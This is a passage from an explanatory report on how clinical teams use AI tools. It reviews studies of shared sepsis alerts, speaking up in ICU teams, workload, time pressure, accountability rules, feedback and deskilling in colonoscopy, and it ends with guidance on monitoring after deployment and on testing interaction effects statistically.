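Most of the experiments described so far paired one clinician with one AI. In a hospital, several people often act on the same AI output. For example, a nurse may see a sepsis alert, a resident examine the patient and an attending physician approve the antibiotics. The result then depends partly on whether the person who notices an error can get it corrected, which a reader study can't measure.

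The evidence on clinical teams that use AI is much thinner than the evidence from reader studies. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers on human-AI teaming from many fields. Of these, 27 studied one person with one AI, 23 studied groups of peers, and five studied clinical workflows or other work between experts and clients. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. The researchers chose the papers for variety, so the counts don't estimate each type's share of the field. Of the 27 one-person studies, 14 described their results with words such as "teamwork" or "coordination", so a hospital can't rely on an abstract to determine whether a study tested a team.

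### What changes when several people share an AI

The person who sees an alert may not be allowed to act on it. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units. Nurses needed a physician's approval before giving medication, and a head of nursing education said that nurses at the bedside sometimes see clearly what a patient needs but have to wait. An alert sent only to the nurse reaches someone who can't prescribe, and one sent only to the physician may reach someone who is busy with another patient.

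Sharing an AI also gives a team more chances to catch the AI's errors, but only if people say what they notice. Suppose a physician catches 60% of the errors, a nurse checking separately also notices 60%, and the physician accepts every valid objection. If their misses are independent, the team would catch 84% of the errors when the nurse always speaks up, but only 60% when the nurse stays silent.

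| Arrangement | AI errors caught |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 60% |
| Nurse also checks and always objects | 84% |
| Nurse objects half the time | 72% |
| Nurse objects half the time, and the physician relaxes and catches only 40% | 58% |

In the last row, two people catch fewer errors than the physician would alone, because each leaves part of the checking to the other.

Rules about who may challenge the AI affect these figures. *The AI Colleague* argues that a team working with AI needs explicit norms for accepting, contesting and overriding its recommendations, and must document and justify its decisions, including those that depart from the AI's output. But if a hospital requires staff to write a justification only when they reject the AI's advice, accepting it becomes the quicker choice on a busy shift.

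### Transactive memory and speaking up

Transactive memory is a team's shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets members get information from the right person. When a team uses an AI, members also need to know what information the AI holds. Speaking up means voicing ideas, doubts or concerns to someone who may be able to act on them. Staff often hold back because they fear embarrassment or conflict.

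Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, studied both topics among 180 intensive care physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. They randomly formed 45 teams of four, and each team diagnosed and treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and every participant had used it for at least six months. Participants consulted it by searching its screens for information, often while changing its settings.

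An observer coded 9,850 events from video, such as asking a colleague for information, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis or voicing a doubt. Two physicians scored each team's care, and the researchers split the teams at the median score. They then calculated whether one behavior immediately followed another more or less often than expected by chance. A z value above 1.96 means significantly more often, and a value below −1.96 means significantly less often.

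| Sequence | Higher-performing teams (z) | Lower-performing teams (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The higher-performing teams were the only ones in which consulting the AI led to new hypotheses and doubts more often than expected by chance. They consulted it about 16 times per 20 minutes, compared with 19 times in the other teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

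As with any moderator, the difference between the groups needs its own test. The groups were about the same size, so dividing the gap between their z values by √2 gives a rough z value for the difference. It is 1.0 for new hypotheses, which could easily arise by chance, and 3.0 for speaking up, which would rarely arise by chance. The 3.0 is probably too high, because the calculation treats thousands of events from 45 teams as independent.

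Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to object when they can point to the AI's information, because the objection feels less personal. Their study design can't confirm this. A nurse who already doubts the diagnosis may look at the ventilator for support before objecting. Capable teams may also both read the ventilator well and speak freely, without either causing the other. The negative results for colleagues may have arisen because clinicians often ask several questions in a row and the analysis counted only the next event.

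An observational study like this can show which behaviors occur together and suggest what to test. Researchers could test whether the AI makes people speak up by randomly assigning teams to see its data on a shared screen or on one member's screen. All 45 teams had the AI, so measuring augmentation would also require teams without it.

### A model for critical care

Korentsides and colleagues adapt the input-mediator-output model described earlier to critical care. In this model, the results of one round feed into the next. As Shi and colleagues summarize it, the inputs are team composition and interface design, the mediators are trust, communication and coordination, and the output is performance.

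For a sepsis alert, the inputs would include how many nurses are on shift and whose screen shows the alert. The mediators would include whether the nurse believes the alert and tells the physician, and the output might be the time until the patient gets antibiotics. If the alert turns out to be false, the nurse may trust the next one less. A hospital where treatment is slow can use this sequence to look for the step that failed. For example, a nurse may have believed the alert but been unable to pass it on.

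The model puts the factors in order but doesn't estimate how much each one matters. Its feedback loop also shows why the ventilator study is hard to interpret. Good communication may improve a team's performance, but a team that is doing well may also communicate more freely.

### A sepsis system in daily use

Interviews with staff who use an AI can reveal effects on teamwork that experiments miss. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed US hospital that used TREWS, a machine learning system that warns of sepsis. In the emergency department, the alerts helped physicians and nurses decide which patients to see next, so the system changed the order of the team's work as well as informing diagnosis. One nurse said that staff tried to get flagged patients to a physician sooner, or to start some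 of the work at triage.

Physicians said they kept final responsibility and relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with the system. None of the clinicians fully understood its calculations, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, but they didn't see this as a reason to avoid the system. They had come to trust it by watching it work, hearing colleagues and department heads recommend it, and questioning its developers. In response to feedback, the developers had also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Alerts came somewhat later as a result, but staff could verify them at the bedside.

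These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians thought about the system, but weaker evidence of how it affected them. Physicians said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis without "swaying" them, yet the experiments described earlier show that advice often sways clinicians. The study also covered only one hospital, where adoption was unusually high, and the listed author affiliations included Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI.

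Over two years at five hospitals, staff entered evaluations for 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report response rates of 6% to 45% for most other systems. But staff entered evaluations for only 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. Some clinicians may have acted before recording their evaluation, but the 89% figure alone does not show that nearly half of the alerts had no recorded response in the first hour.

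*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, also found clear differences in results between decision support built into clinical workflows and support that delivered passive alerts. In one study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with AI support. In another, of 20,506 patients, prompts triggered by an algorithm raised the share with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Reader studies can't measure these outcomes. But the studies in the review used different tools for different conditions, so comparing them doesn't show how much building AI into the workflow helped. That would require a trial that delivered the same AI's output both within the workflow and as passive alerts.

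### Effects on workload

An AI can save effort in one part of a task and add it in another, for example by drafting a note that a physician then has to check. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals that measured workload or burnout with validated questionnaires. The benefits were clearest for AI that drafts notes from recorded conversations with patients. Across three studies, the odds of burnout were about half as high after this AI was introduced as before (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86).

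That interval describes the average effect across such studies. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise at a hospital that buys the same kind of tool. Most participants had also volunteered to try the AI early, and most studies had no control group.

The findings on AI that reads images or supports decisions are more relevant to the arrangements described so far, but they are mixed. Bang judged them too different to pool and rated their certainty as very low. The table shows the studies with comparable figures for before and after AI was introduced, or with and without it. Most used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar strains.

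| AI | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts for children | Emergency department, 6 months | Workload rose from 43 to 57 |
| Prostate MRI detection | Radiology department, 6 months | No significant change in workload; reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes |
| Support for major blood transfusion | Simulation, one session | Workload 57.1 with AI, 64.5 with paper |
| Guidance for pediatricians | Simulation, one session | Mental demand 6.3 with AI, 11.8 without |

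Of the four tools, only the two tested in simulations reduced workload; the other two were tested in working departments. Participants in a simulation have one task, so the tool can't interrupt anything else. In an emergency department, each alert competes with other patients for clinicians' attention, and false alerts add work. Four studies of different tools can't establish this explanation, but they are a reason to distrust workload figures from a vendor's demonstration.

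Individual questionnaires can also miss work that shifts from one person to another. If an AI saves ten physicians five minutes each but gives one nurse an extra 40 minutes of checking, the group saves ten minutes in total, so the average across all staff improves even though the nurse's shift becomes much harder.

### Time pressure

Clinicians with less time might rely on AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this with its 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI two weeks later. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

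| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers changed to wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Participants moved significantly closer to the AI's estimate when they had to hurry. The AI also reduced their average error more under the countdown (by 3.1 points instead of 1.8), but this could be due to chance. Participants changed right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice equally often in both conditions. The researchers conclude that time pressure made those mistakes more severe, but the average severity in each condition comes from only 19 answers, and the difference between the averages is about 1.3 times its standard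 error.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same research group, also found that time pressure lowered pathologists' confidence and increased their reliance on AI. Under time pressure, their acceptance of the AI's advice depended less on how close it was to their own first estimate. Outside medicine, some studies have found that time pressure increases reliance on automation, while others have found that it reduces it.

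If hurried clinicians follow the AI more often when they disagree with it, they will accept more of its good corrections (higher d) and keep fewer of their own right answers when it is wrong (lower s). A reliable AI would then help a hospital most on its busiest shifts, but an unreliable one would also do the most harm then. The pathology experiment is too small to confirm this, and its countdown imperfectly imitates hospital pressure, which usually comes from having many cases.

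### Responsibility without control

A clinician may be formally responsible for a decision without having the time or information to control it. Suppose a physician is responsible for 60 results drafted by an AI and has an hour to sign them off. A proper check takes three minutes, so the physician can check only 20. If three of the 60 results are wrong and a proper check finds 80% of errors, the physician will find an average of 0.8 of the three errors.

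Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, argue that clinicians should be fully accountable only if they can interpret, predict and control the AI. If clinicians can't, and the AI is less reliable than people, Bienefeld and colleagues advise either not using it or moving accountability away from clinicians. If the AI is at least as reliable as people, they suggest considering full automation. That would end the mismatch between accountability and control, but it would also remove the clinician who might notice when the AI performs badly for a particular patient.

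Their argument draws on interviews with 61 intensive care clinicians and a survey of 19 data scientists. About 73% of the data scientists thought AI could eventually monitor patient data without human input, while about 90% thought diagnosis would always need a person. The first figure was reported as 72.7%, which matches 8 out of 11 respondents but is impossible with 19, so it may be based on fewer people than the study reports. Both figures are opinions about what AI could do, collected before the current generation of models.

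Unclear responsibility can also make clinicians use AI too little. Gonzalez and colleagues note that this ambiguity can make people more reluctant to delegate to AI. A physician who expects blame for following the AI but none for ignoring it has a reason to reject its corrections even when they are right.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that names a responsible physician but gives that physician no time to check the system's output would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

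These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Some triage tools could fall into both groups, so a hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing which date applies.

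Since December 2016, the US 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some software that gives clinicians recommendations from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from device regulation. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify. Other software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it. This requirement doesn't guarantee that clinicians have time for the review. At the hospital using TREWS, competing demands limited clinicians' ability to explore which measurements had contributed to an alert.

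### Questions to settle before deployment

de Hond, Vosslamber and colleagues (2025), in *When, where, who, what, and why?*, developed a method for mapping clinical decisions in intensive care before an AI arrives. They say it needs further validation elsewhere, but a hospital can use the questions in their title to work out who will do what with each output. It should have written answers to the following questions before staff start using the tool.

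1. **Who sees the output, and can that person act on it?** The answer should name a role for every shift, including nights and weekends. If the first person to see an alert can't order treatment, the hospital should either alert someone who can at the same time or give the first person a limited power to act, such as ordering a blood test.

2. **What happens if nobody responds?** Each type of alert needs a time limit and a next person to contact. The hospital should track the share of alerts that pass the limit, because a high response rate by the end of the day can hide dangerous delays. It should also decide whom a nurse can call if the physician dismisses an alert that the nurse thinks is right.

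3. **Who can override the AI, and who can object?** Accepting and rejecting its advice should take about the same amount of paperwork. Staff without the authority to override it still need a way to record an objection before anyone acts. Those records would let the hospital calculate how often objections were right and how often colleagues listened to them.

4. **Whose workload will change, and by how much?** TREWS raised about 7 alerts per 100 hospital visits screened, or 20 per 300. If each takes a nurse three minutes and a physician five, 300 visits would require an hour of nursing time and 100 minutes of physician time. The hospital should measure workload separately for each profession before and after the AI's introduction, and decide in advance which other tasks staff can drop and how large an increase would lead it to change the alerts or switch them off.

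## Training, feedback and changes in skill over time

A clinician's retention rate (s) and correction rate (d) can change over months of using the same tool. The clinician may learn which of the tool's answers to distrust, or may become less practiced at working without it. A hospital influences both rates through how it trains staff and whether they find out which answers were right.

### Learning when to rely on an AI

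To learn when to rely on an AI, a clinician has to see the case, the AI's answer and later the correct answer. Cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed are the most useful, because the correct answer shows which of them was right. Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree about 20 possible rib fractures and 20 possible collections of fluid around the lung. Follow-up shows that the tool was right about 5 of the fractures and 17 of the fluid collections. If the radiologist then overrules the tool on fractures and accepts its answer on fluid, they should be right in about 32 of the next 40 similar disagreements, compared with 22 if they always followed the tool and 18 if they never did.

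A radiologist who disagrees with an AI on 40 cases can't tell which of them was right without learning the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were not clinicians discussed questions with AI assistants that had been more or less helpful in earlier rounds. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, their reliance on good and bad assistants diverged. In a second experiment without feedback, their reliance did not change systematically over the rounds. Participants' ratings of the assistants partly reflected the difference in quality but did not affect whose advice they followed.

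Feedback in medicine is often late. In a lung cancer experiment described below, researchers needed three years of follow-up to confirm that a nodule was benign, and a hospital may have replaced the software by then. Feedback can also be missing, for example when a patient goes to another hospital. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that gave participants no feedback, to imitate professional settings where it is absent or much delayed.

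Selective feedback may be worse, because it can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans for possible cancer. The radiologist agrees with 60 of the alerts and orders biopsies, which find 30 cancers. The radiologist dismisses the other 40 alerts, though 8 of those patients also have cancer. The biopsies reveal the 30 false alarms, but the 8 missed cancers stay hidden until those patients develop symptoms. The radiologist will probably conclude that the tool raises too many false alarms and dismiss more of its alerts. A radiologist who dismissed every alert would get no feedback. A hospital can correct this by following up a random sample of dismissed alerts.

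### Feedback in 74 earlier studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked which of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues told participants the correct answers during the task. Only 10 did, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effects. The typical study had one session, no practice cases and no feedback, and the median number of cases was 30, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

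The table compares people working with AI against the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying within the credible interval.

| Conditions | Effects | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
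| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This may be because an explanation gives people something to check against the outcomes. For example, a radiologist who sees heatmaps and later learns the diagnoses can discover that the tool is usually wrong when it highlights bone. Without the diagnoses, the heatmap may only make the tool's answer more persuasive.

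None of the 74 studies experimentally varied whether participants got feedback. These comparisons are between studies, so the studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. The tasks in the studies with feedback included judging beer reviews, predicting basketball games and screening baggage X-rays, and the closest to medicine was classifying images of livers. According to the researchers' list, the 24 effects with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those moderators explains the result, but a combination of them or an unrecorded difference could still explain it.

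A re-analysis of three studies that published case-by-case results gives more direct evidence of learning. Participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Almost all the feedback came after every case, which is rare on a ward but easy to arrange in training with past cases. The findings are therefore a better guide to designing a training course than to what staff will learn in daily work.

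### AI as assistant and as tutor

*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in both training and practice with 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. All the students attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then watched a 25-minute lesson on real patients. For half of them, the lecturer also explained an AI's outlines of suspicious nodules, its measurements and its estimates of the probability of cancer. The students then judged whether nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous. Half of those who had watched each version of the lesson could see the AI's output for every scan. Random assignment put 84 students in each of the four resulting groups.

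The main outcome was a score in which students gained their confidence rating, from 1 to 10, for each right answer and lost it for each wrong one. The last three columns of the table come from the study's regression estimates.

| Use of AI | Mean score | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| Assistant in the test only | 137 | 75% | 71% | 80% |
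| Tutor in the lesson only | 98 | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| Both | 161 | 81% | 83% | 79% |

The assistant raised accuracy more than the tutor did, but students who had only the tutor took the test without AI, so their gain was in their own skill. Either one alone made students miss more cancers, and accuracy rose only because they raised fewer false alarms. Students who had both caught the most cancers. A teaching hospital that gave students the assistant without the tutor could therefore improve their accuracy while making them miss more cancers, their most dangerous error.

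The lesson seems to have made students more willing to accept good advice. Among students with the assistant, those who had taken the AI lesson rejected its correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Both groups rejected its wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues argue that mere familiarity with the AI would have made students accept more of its wrong answers too. The argument is plausible but rests on very few scans, because the students' rates of disagreement imply that the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 30. The experiment ended with this test, so it does not show how much the students would remember a year later.

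### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Experienced doctors face the opposite risk, that relying on an AI will weaken a skill they already have. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). In one randomized trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

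*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms made little difference.

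The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI) because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier schedules may have left doctors rushed or tired. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which they could have used to test this. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Heavier workloads or lower-risk patients could explain why both later rates were lower, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

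Critics also argue, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports, that a real loss of skill is hard to square with the study's other outcomes, which showed no significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the confidence interval included changes of nearly half in either direction.

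Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habit would be no better for patients examined without AI, but it may need a different remedy. A reminder to search the whole bowel might restore a habit, while a lost skill needs practice. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

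### Later colonoscopy studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

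| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), even though their raw rate rose by more than 4 points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors had below-average rates at the start and performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's raw rate. The group had also gained about 17 months of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

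For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). That interval includes a fall of about 5 points, but not one as large in relative terms as the Polish estimate (0.69), though the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and that any loss may fade after the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose because the AI hadn't helped them. Most hospitals that buy an AI will keep using it, with occasional outages, so they are closer to the Polish situation.

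*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, also tested doctors who went on using AI. A hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and over three years the adenoma detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. This is reassuring, although three years of practice could have offset a loss of skill here too.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But if both groups of patients had the same number of cancers, doctors using AI must have missed more than half of them. A difference between the two groups seems more likely, since the study matched patients on recorded characteristics instead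 of randomizing them.

One study found a decline and two didn't, which is good reason to measure performance without AI, but not to withhold a tool that helps.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician already had. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because the AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms together with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning an AI's mistakes. It adds that never-skilling is not limited to trainees, because experienced clinicians can be novices in part of their work, for example with a disease they have rarely seen.

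Losing a skill and never acquiring it require different tests. *AI as Teammate* (2026) notes that deskilling is visible because a clinician does worse on assessments that previously showed competence, and that restoring the missing practice should in principle remedy it. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier, higher score for comparison. If trainees score 70% without AI every year, their record looks stable, even if earlier trainees reached 85% by the end of the program. A hospital must therefore compare trainees with a fixed standard or with people who trained without AI.

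The randomized evidence for never-skilling comes from outside medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better on math practice problems but worse afterward without it. A version of the AI designed to guide them instead of giving answers largely prevented the harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. The students at West China Hospital benefited from AI in their training, but a lecturer explained its output and they did not use it to avoid the work.

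van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if clinicians spend the attention it frees on other parts of the job. Their comparison is with calculators and autopilot. But clinicians also use their own skill to catch the AI's errors. In the earlier example where an 80% accurate clinician and an 88% accurate AI are right together in 88.6% of cases, a fall in the clinician's own accuracy to 74% would lower that figure to 86.0%. The loss would therefore harm patients even if the AI never went offline, unless the freed attention produced a larger benefit elsewhere.

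### Monitoring after deployment

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) reports that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep evaluating the AI they use. A hospital should therefore budget for monitoring when it buys the tool. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues draw on aviation, where pilots keep practicing manual flight, and note that nobody can assess deskilling without measurements. The following procedure combines their proposals with the evidence above.

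1. Measure each clinician without AI before the tool arrives, using past cases with known outcomes. Routine results are too noisy for judging individuals. If a doctor's adenoma detection rate is about 28%, chance alone will often move it by 6 points between one set of 100 colonoscopies and the next. Even a whole department would need about 800 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one.

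2. Start under supervision. Clinicians should first practice on past cases, recording an answer, seeing the AI's output and then learning the correct answer at once. This avoids the three-year wait for a benign nodule. If the tool is wrong in 12% of cases, 50 random cases will contain only about six errors, so the hospital should add more and tell staff the true error rate. A senior colleague can then review each clinician's first live cases until s and d reach levels that the hospital set in advance.

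3. Keep testing clinicians without AI. Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice and unannounced breaks from the AI, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without it separately. Past cases or simulations avoid withholding a useful tool from patients. In sequential mode, clinicians' first answers also provide a continuous record, though they may try less hard when they know help is coming. No study described here establishes how often to test, but the Polish doctors' results changed within three months, so quarterly tests are a reasonable start.

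4. Review disagreements and tell clinicians the outcomes. The review should include a random sample of dismissed alerts, because routine care rarely reveals whether those were right. It should also include some cases where the clinician and the AI agreed, since they may share an error. Ong and colleagues propose tracking how often clinicians and the AI agree, to detect over-reliance. In the example above, with a yes-or-no question, the clinician's final answer would match the AI's in about 85% of cases. A rise to 95% could mean that the clinician had stopped checking or that the AI had improved, and only the correct answers can show which.

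5. Repeat the tests after every model update. The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and look at every answer that changed, as well as the overall accuracy. A new version might correct 50 of the old one's 120 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 30 others. Its accuracy would rise from 88% to 90%, but staff would have no experience of the 30 new errors and might keep rejecting the 50 answers that are now right. They should therefore practice on both groups of cases before the new version goes live.

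## How to test whether a factor changes the benefit

To show that a factor such as seniority changes the benefit of AI, researchers have to test whether the gains of junior and senior clinicians differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and epidemiologists call it effect modification. A hospital can use the following steps to design its own study or judge a published one.

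1. State the factor, the outcome and the expected direction before collecting data. "Trust in AI" is too vague, for example. Of the 57 healthcare studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own ratings and 17 observed their behavior, and the two can disagree. The direction matters because almost any pattern looks sensible afterwards. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, describe a trial whose researchers expected the drug vasopressin to help most in severe septic shock. It seemed to help most in milder cases, and the failed prediction is a reason to doubt that result.

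2. Measure the clinician, the AI and the two together on the same cases, as described earlier. If juniors read cases on which the AI is 95% accurate and seniors read cases on which it is 80% accurate, the cases alone could explain why juniors gain more. The same answers also give the retention rate (s) and the correction rate (d), which need separate tests. With the 80% clinician and 88% AI of the earlier example and independent errors, a new display that raised d by 0.10 and lowered s by 0.18 would leave the team's accuracy almost unchanged. A test of overall accuracy would miss both changes.

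3. Randomize the AI, and randomize the factor too if possible. Researchers can randomly assign the order of judgment, the training or the form of the output. They can't assign seniority, so a difference between juniors and seniors may come from something else that differs between them, such as the hospitals they work in.

4. Measure the factor before clinicians use the AI. Schandelmaier and colleagues give the example of an intensive care trial in which strict insulin treatment seemed to raise deaths among patients who stayed under three days and lower them among those who stayed longer. But the treatment itself shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer alike. Comparing clinicians who came to trust an AI with those who didn't has the same flaw, because the AI's performance influenced who ended up in which group.

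5. Test the interaction itself, and report its size with a confidence interval.

### The regression and its coefficients

The usual test is a regression that includes the AI, the factor and the product of the two:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × senior + b₃ × (AI × senior) + error.

Here AI is 1 for readings with AI and 0 for readings without it, and senior is 1 for seniors and 0 for juniors. Suppose juniors improve from 70% to 78% and seniors from 85% to 88%.

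| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 70 | Juniors' accuracy without AI |
| b₁ | 8 | Juniors' gain from AI |
| b₂ | 15 | Seniors' lead over juniors without AI |
| b₃ | −5 | Seniors' gain minus juniors' gain |

Adding all four gives the seniors' accuracy with AI, 88%. Only b₃ measures moderation.

b₁ is the gain in whichever group has the value 0, though readers often mistake it for the average gain. If the researchers had given seniors the 0, b₁ would be 3 and b₃ would be +5. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, recommends using −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1. Then b₁ is the average gain across two equal groups, here 5.5 points, and b₃ is still −5. A reader's comment under the post describes a study of hospital safety that treated b₁ as the average effect. The coefficient for leadership was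 about +1 and the interaction with hospital size about −1, so the estimated effect of leadership was about 1 in small hospitals and about 0 in large ones. The study concluded that leadership mattered in general, and more so in small hospitals.

### Significant in one group but not in the other

Now suppose that each of the two gains has a standard error of 3 points. The juniors' gain of 8 is statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the seniors' gain of 3 is not (p = 0.32). A paper might conclude that AI helps juniors but not seniors. The difference between the gains is 5 points, and its standard error is

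√(3² + 3²) = 4.2.

Dividing 5 by 4.2 gives a z value of about 1.2 (p = 0.24), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 13 points. The data are consistent with a large advantage for juniors, no difference, or a small advantage for seniors.

Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, found the same problem in trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment significantly reduced fractures in women under 60 (relative risk 0.67, p = 0.03) but not in older women (0.88, p = 0.22). However, the difference between the age groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

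The opposite mistake is to conclude that two gains are the same because their confidence intervals overlap. With the same standard errors, gains of 12 and 3 points have overlapping intervals, but the 9-point difference is significant (p = 0.03).

The formula requires independent estimates. When juniors and seniors read the same cases, an unusual case can shift both gains together, so the formula is only a first check. A full analysis should include the cases in the regression.

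### Why interactions need large samples

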